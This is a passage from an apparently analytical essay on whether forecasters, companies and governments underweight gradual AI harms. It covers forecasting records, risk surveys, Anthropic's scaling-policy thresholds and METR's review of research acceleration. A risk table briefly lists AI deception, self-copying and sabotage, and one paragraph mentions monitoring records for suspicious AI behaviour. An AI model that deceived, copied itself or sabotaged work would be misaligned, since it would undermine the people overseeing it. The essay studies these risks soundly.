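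Shifting baselines should have a similar effect. Suppose people compare the present with four years ago. An AI capability that doubles every year will always be 16 times as large, which is hard to miss, but a profession that loses 2% of its skill each year will always look only about 8% worse, even after thirty years, when it has lost about 45%. Standards for AI do seem to move. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* includes a friend's remark that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike. But people may also change a definition because they have learned, for example, that a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to detect.

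The public does not seem complacent about AI capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared the general public with economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and highly accurate forecasters. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances by 2030. But people can expect better models without understanding how quantities build up over time, so they could be right about capabilities and still misjudge how harms accumulate.

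The bathtub experiments are an imperfect guide to slow AI harms. They gave people the inflow and the outflow and tested whether they could combine them. For most slow AI harms, nobody has measured either flow, so even someone who reasons perfectly could not work out how much harm has accumulated. Experts may also do better than students because they can use models and ask colleagues to check their work. Technical training alone did not keep the MIT students from making mistakes, but Sterner and colleagues' results suggest a simple precaution. A regulator could require every assessment of an AI harm to state what adds to it, what removes it and which is larger.

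People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate inertia. For example, some wrongly believe that past emissions have already committed the planet to decades of further warming. Someone who has just learned how gradual build-up works might likewise assume that every AI harm accumulates, including harms that people repair as fast as they occur.

The closest large experiment on public reactions to AI's progress varied when a threat would arrive, not whether it would arrive gradually or suddenly. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Some read that experts expected AI to threaten many jobs by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group was given no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports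 that people who read the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. They may have been indifferent or may not have believed the forecast. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the same survey might have a different result today.

Two registered studies may soon provide more evidence. *Anticipating AI* is an experiment on beliefs about technological progress that was due to finish in September 2026. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* used videos in June 2026 and measured support for AI regulation, among other things. Neither registration includes results.

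No published experiment seems to have tested whether people give a gradual AI harm less weight than a sudden one of the same size. Researchers could describe an AI accident to one group and a build-up of AI errors to another. Both harms would have an expected toll of 550 deaths over ten years and be equally hard to prevent. The researchers would then ask participants how much they would spend on prevention. If the second group chose to spend less, the researchers would need to ask why, because some people might reasonably expect to learn from the first few years and spend more later.

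## Whether forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities and harms

Laboratory experiments suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, but skilled forecasters study past data and learn from their scores. Since 2022, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI progress that anyone can now compare with what happened.

If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, about one of them should happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that the forecasts were too low. The forecaster has made a mistake if such events happen much more often than that, or if the evidence available at the time supported a higher probability.

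### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament. Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

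Three of those questions were about how well language models would score on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

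| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models helped to produce them all, so the true figure could be as high as 2.3%. The results badly surprised the forecasters, but may amount to a single surprise about language models rather than four separate ones.

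The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

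Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar split between benchmarks and other measures in older forecasts on 69 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Prieto doubts that all of these were good measures of AI progress, since one counted supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

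### The 2025 survey

Forecasters did better when AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. The table comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the survey results. On RE-Bench, 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is what human experts achieved.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
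| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents' largest error was underestimating cybersecurity scores. Some had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity contests might also be good at attacking computers. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that companies trained their models to do well on it.

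These people were not typical forecasters. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also forecast only one year ahead, whereas the 2022 forecasters forecast up to three. Either difference could explain the better results. Within the survey, though, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected them later.

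### Forecasts that events overtook

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The panel, known as LEAP, has repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and earlier models had together already solved three of the 15.

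A stronger example comes from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

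A rise in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. But METR had also published a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which would have brought the horizon to about 5.8 hours. The faster estimate was public three months before the survey, so this looks like under-forecasting and not just bad luck.

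The experts' longer-term forecast was even more cautious, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Together with their forecast for 2026, this implies a doubling time of about three years, far longer than any METR has estimated. The two medians come from separate questions, though, so any one expert may not have held both views. METR's November results suggest that the 80% horizon is now about eight hours. If so, models reached that level more than three years before the experts' median date.

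The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030.

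Some forecasts were low more because of the award's rules than because of the mathematics. The rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and the award, and many sceptical panelists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. Others argued that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Panelists who gave higher chances often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution was close, while sceptics tended to ignore or dismiss such claims from companies. It is usually sensible to distrust a company promoting its own work, but here that distrust made forecasts less accurate.

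Todd also scores forecasts Todd made as a panel member. In August 2025, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. This is reasonable when the evidence is unclear, but the forecast will be too low if the faster trend continues.

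People who correct for past caution can overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra expected over 100 hours. In November, METR estimated it at about a work week, or 40 hours. That was well above the first forecast and well below the second, though the year had a month left and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

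Changes like this make forecasts hard to score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence that forecasters use, found that many results come from a few sources and that new versions of a benchmark do not always keep the old scale. For example, the organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that AI Digest's respondents were forecasting.

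### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known predictions overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most publicized predictions, and bold claims get more attention, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

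*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, provides a fairer test because it made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two members of the project found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected to take a year would take 16 months. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

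Most panels have therefore underestimated AI capabilities, though some of the most prominent people who expected fast progress have overestimated them. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions is also a poor guide to whose views on catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between this accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

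### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

Far fewer forecasts about harm have been settled, and some of those measure danger only indirectly. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for the cybersecurity rating rising from low to medium, 65% for the autonomy rating doing the same, and 30% for the rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rising from medium to high. All three ratings rose. If the three outcomes were independent, the forecasts would imply about a 12% chance of this happening, so the result is only weak evidence of bias.

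The biological and chemical rating rose because OpenAI judged that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Many respondents had focused on another way to reach the high rating, helping an expert invent a truly new threat, and had thought that too difficult. The rating depends partly on how cautious the company is, and it doesn't measure how many people have been injured.

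The fourth question asked whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion, the risk that models could change what people believe, would rise to "high". Nobody could settle it, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Of the ratings in the survey, persuasion was the closest to a slow harm, since influence on people's beliefs could build up over many conversations.

Respondents' worst numerical miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the $6.4 billion figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals for revenue contained the actual result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench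 Verified.

Respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. A respondent who expected visible harm to alarm the public would have been wrong about the public's reaction, whether or not harm had grown.

### Biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found that experts had underestimated what models could do. For the study, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

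Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Had the experts known this, their 0.3% estimate would, by their own reasoning, have been up to five times as high. They also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also made their models' protections harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

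A later trial suggests that the gap between AI models' test scores and the danger they pose is larger than experts thought. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about an experiment run by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All the novices could use the internet, and half could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards switched off.

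| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five novices succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI helped somewhat, but the trial suggests that the typical forecaster greatly overestimated how much it would help. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, and forecasters expected later ones to help more, predicting that 11% of novices would succeed by 2030.

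In biology, experts expected a model to take longer to pass a test than it did, but they also overestimated how much models would help a beginner in a laboratory. A forecaster who corrected only the first mistake would therefore have become too pessimistic.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

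| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts considered even slow progress risky. A 2% chance of losing a tenth of the world's roughly eight billion people means an expected toll of about 16 million deaths. At least nine-tenths of the risk in each scenario comes after 2030, and half comes after 2050.

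But slow progress in AI is different from a slow route to harm, because a sudden accident could happen in the slow scenario and people could gradually lose control of their institutions in the rapid one. The forecast risk also grows more slowly after 2050 in both scenarios. With slow progress, it grows by about 0.05 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.02 a year after that. With rapid progress, it grows by 0.2 points a year and then by 0.1. If the experts had mainly feared an accumulating risk, the yearly increase should have risen over time, unless they also expected defences to improve.

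The question leaves out many slow routes to catastrophe. If AI caused 1% of the population to die each year, about 5% would die in any five years, so the deaths would not count as a catastrophe even after 20 years, when about 18% had died. A loss of political power that killed nobody would not count either. The survey's question about smaller harms has a similar gap. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Thousands of separate AI errors that each killed one patient might never count as such an event.

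Wording can also change the answers. In an earlier survey by the Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. The 2026 estimates come from a more expert group, but a figure like 0.08% may still depend heavily on how the question is asked.

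Readers also objected that, in a LEAP question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and respondents could not choose "none of these". The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that rapid progress best matched events. Two people could both answer 30% even if one was almost certain that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario and the other thought this only slightly more likely than not. The Institute later corrected the wording.

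The panel's cybercrime forecasts are easier to check. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast $46 billion for that year if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so even the higher figure assumes that growth will slow. Growth may slow, since three years is a short period to extrapolate from and banks and police can respond. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat trend extrapolation, so the experts need a good reason to expect less than the trend.

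### Forecasting slow harms

Someone who expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours, when the actual figure was eight hours, misjudged the speed of a fast trend. They may have less time to prepare than they thought, but the error doesn't show that they ignored harms that build up slowly. The underestimate of revenue may be more relevant, because people who pay more for AI probably use it more, and reliance grows with use. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. But most also correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

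Forecasters have sometimes expected slow social harms too early. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year prediction called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the prediction's technical forecasts mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo had expected a surge in AI propaganda, AI persuasion that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. Propaganda did increase, but less than he predicted. This is one person's record, and some of these harms may still arrive, but it is evidence that forecasters do not always underestimate gradual harms.

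Such forecasts could look wrong for years because AI capabilities take time to have effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster explaining a forecast about self-driving cars compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because the cars must spread from city to city under different regulations. If harms follow the same pattern, a low count of harms in 2026 is weak evidence that the count will stay low.

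Better forecasters would help only if someone could later score their answers. AI systems are already close to the best people at questions that can be settled quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Neither result shows whether AI can predict harms that take decades to appear.

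LEAP's panelists expect some slow harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Scoring these answers would first require deciding how to measure a meaningful relationship and how to separate AI's effect from other changes over those 20 years.

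A forecast about hiring is easier to score. At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with no more than a year's experience fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040, and that some panelists blamed AI and others the wider economy. If the forecast is right, these companies could spend 15 years training few beginners. To find out whether programmers lose skill as a result, the panel could also forecast how well those hired in 2026 will perform without AI in 2036.

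## How present decisions treat slow AI risks

A forecast of programmers' skills in 2036 helps only if governments or companies act on it. Comparing what experts consider dangerous with what these institutions test, regulate and fund is one way to check whether they give slow AI risks too little weight.

### What experts fear and what institutions cover

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts judged how much harm 24 AI risks could cause in the next five years, each rating only the risks in their own field. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

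The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. They put five risks above 10% even with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Saeri and colleagues did not sort the risks by speed, but three of those five would mostly build up gradually.

The table compares the five with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sets thresholds of ability or use that call for stronger safeguards.

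| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with measures | Likely course | Threshold in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 12% | Mostly sudden | Yes, for sabotage by AI systems |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Sudden | Chemical and biological weapons only |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Gradual | None |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Gradual | None |
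| Concentration of power | 11% | Mostly gradual | Only if AI speeds up research enough to upset the global balance of power |

The similar percentages don't mean the five risks deserve equal weight. A rise in unemployment could cost $100 billion over five years without killing anyone. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so they would count a million deaths as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the cost of that unemployment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

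Some of the gaps in Anthropic's policy also have good explanations. A developer can stop a model from explaining how to make a virus, but it can't prevent unemployment with a filter, and governments are better placed to deal with that problem. Companies also leave out risks for reasons other than how slowly they develop. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from the policy in February, even though cyberattacks are sudden.

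Concentration of power is more likely to be under-weighted. The experts thought ordinary measures would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 18% to 11%, almost as large a cut as the one from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included concentration of power, second only to the 26.8% who included weapons and cyberattacks.

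The survey doesn't suggest that experts generally overlook gradual harms. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Part of the difference may arise because only specialists rated severity, while everyone chose their top concerns. The five-year limit also matters, because if a profession loses its skills over a generation, most of the harm would come after 2030.

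Some laws leave out slow harms by definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A risk that killed 550 people in separate incidents, one at a time, would not qualify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of these, manipulation is the most likely to build up over many conversations.

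Other rules do address slow harms. Another California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware that they may rely on AI too much. These rules are narrower than the ones for catastrophes, but they show that legislators can act on a gradual harm without waiting for a disaster.

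Spending is harder to compare because funders rarely sort grants by how quickly a harm develops. In 2024, the British government announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's wider effects. A year later, its AI institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The first programme also covers sudden attacks, so the two sums are only a rough guide to priorities, and they aren't evidence of how funding should be split.

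### Risk registers and rankings

The British government assesses sudden and slow risks separately. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, and plots each one on a grid of likelihood and impact. Officials estimate the chance of a malicious attack over the next two years and of other events over the next five. In 2025 the government published a Chronic Risks Analysis of dangers that wear down the economy, society or national security over a longer period. These include AI, but the analysis does not plot them on the register's grid.

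This separation avoids meaningless questions, such as how likely antibiotic resistance is to "happen" within two years, but it also makes the two kinds of risk hard to compare. A minister with £100 million could not tell from the two documents whether to spend more of it on lost skill or on a cyberattack. Estimating the expected harm from both over 20 years would help, although the figures for slow risks would be much less certain.

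Each year the World Economic Forum asks more than a thousand experts and leaders how severe about 33 global risks will be over the next two years and the next ten. Its reports rank "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" very differently for the two periods.

| Report | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

Respondents may expect the worst effects later, so the gap is not evidence of neglect. Rankings are also relative, so AI can rank 30th because wars and trade disputes seem more pressing. Some near-term harm from AI may also be counted under misinformation, which ranked first or second in the two-year outlook of all three reports.

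But a government that used only the two-year list could start too late on safeguards that take years to prepare, because AI would still rank near the bottom when work had to begin. The two-year outlook in the 2032 report will end in 2034, the same year as the ten-year outlook from 2024, so it can be used to check the earlier concern. If AI still ranks around 30th, either that concern was misplaced or people keep postponing when they expect harm.

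### How a gradual risk passes the tests

Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety policy since 2023. Such a policy typically describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. The developer tests new models for that ability and strengthens its safeguards if a model has it. One such ability in Anthropic's policy is that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of its weights.

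A test for a fully developed danger can miss a partly developed one. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but objected that the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

Gradual risk can also get through when a developer compares each model only with the one before. Suppose each release adds 5% to some risk, and the company treats any increase below 10% as negligible. Every release passes, but after ten of them the risk is 63% higher than at the start:

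1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

If the company had instead set a limit of 20% above the original level, the fourth release would have exceeded it, because four 5% increases compound to about 22%.

Rivals' models can shift the comparison in the same way. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each compares its own with the other's latest, both can truthfully say they added only 5% to the existing risk. The comparison is partly reasonable, because customers can switch to a rival's model. But each release helps justify the next, and neither company takes responsibility for the full 63%.

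Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's risk reports must assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk that its own models add. Readers can therefore see the total rising even if no single release looks dangerous. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, must approve the report.

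A company that sees the total risk is not obliged to stop. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. The commitment had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund at first criticized the change but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep.

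The baseline in a policy can also change. In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, the threshold was progress twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had seen without such help over at least three generations of models. AI also has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

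Leaving out AI's contribution stops the baseline from rising as AI takes over more of the research, but the baseline can still rise for other reasons. If more staff and chips make progress 1.5 times as fast for three generations, the threshold moves from twice the original pace to three times. A company's judgement about what caused the last speed-up therefore affects how soon it will recognise the next one.

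### Two cases from November 2026

Anthropic soon applied its research threshold. In its public *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company stated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

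METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

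"Less than two" was a defensible description of the estimate, and nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But the phrase would also describe a factor of 1.2, and a government that expected 1.2 would prepare less urgently than one that expected almost 2. A single threshold encourages a company to report which side of it a model is on, but the model's distance from the threshold is more useful when the change is gradual.

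Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces how the company changed its account over two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

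Anthropic's policy allows it to act on a forecast, because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in research speed. That rule is sensible for a gradual build-up. Suppose a doubling takes six months to show up in test results and safeguards take a year to build. A company that waits for the results will have its safeguards 18 months after the doubling. If it starts building them six months before the doubling, based on a forecast, they will be ready six months after it.

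A decision based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Companies that sell shares also have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, so the decision may reflect caution about lawsuits as well as a judgement about safety. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, independently thought the threshold had probably been crossed, but her view relied on a study from which Anthropic had removed the most informative evidence.

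Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. Among other things, the company plans to record all critical AI development work, search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and attempt ambitious security research. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Even so, Anthropic has a rule for deciding when AI is speeding up research too much, while its policy has no similar rule for when people rely on AI too much.

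### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some researchers who study present-day harms argue that talk of a sudden AI catastrophe draws attention away from gradual harms. A similar worry is that AI is displacing climate change in public debate. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) says AI has "raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) that people are worrying about the wrong danger. They think the chance of AI destroying humanity is minuscule, because nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. They say companies are relying on AI systems to work out how to build it, with no evidence that the systems will succeed. Meanwhile, the race to build AGI consumes energy. They cite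 a projection that AI will account for 3% of global consumption by 2030, and they expect fossil fuels to supply most of the increase.

AI research could stall for lack of data, better hardware or an idea that nobody has had yet. But people can succeed at something without a precise plan. Farmers bred more productive crops for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. METR found that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, which is some evidence that AI can help build better AI. Uncertainty about the route to AGI is a better reason to give a wide range of estimates than a single minuscule one.

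The climate argument has a similar limit. AI's emissions add to an accumulating stock and deserve attention, but if they made up 3% of the world's total, closing every data centre would still leave most of the problem. The argument is also about energy use rather than how people divide their attention, so it isn't evidence that people who fear AI care less about the climate.

In the experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe reduces concern about other AI harms. They showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried participants more. But reading a few headlines is a weaker test than months of news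 coverage, and present harms are not necessarily gradual.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a harsher test of whether people have what psychologists call a finite pool of worry. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about climate change, but that attention to climate change fell. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) found that people also posted less about the climate on Twitter as the pandemic got worse. People can therefore worry about a new danger without worrying less about an older one, even while they discuss the older one less.

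Institutions may be more limited than individuals in how many risks they can attend to, because evaluators who are busy testing for biological weapons can't study loneliness at the same time. The British government put serious security risks ahead of other harms in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

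Concern about one danger can also create capacity to study another. The government founded the same institute in 2023 largely out of concern about catastrophic risks from frontier models, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) included survey results on emotional reliance. A third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Whether attention to sudden risks helps or harms work on slow ones depends partly on whether budgets grow.

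### Ways to catch a slow build-up

Nobody has yet shown in a controlled trial that a different way of assessing AI catches gradual harm earlier. The best evidence about remedies comes from other fields.

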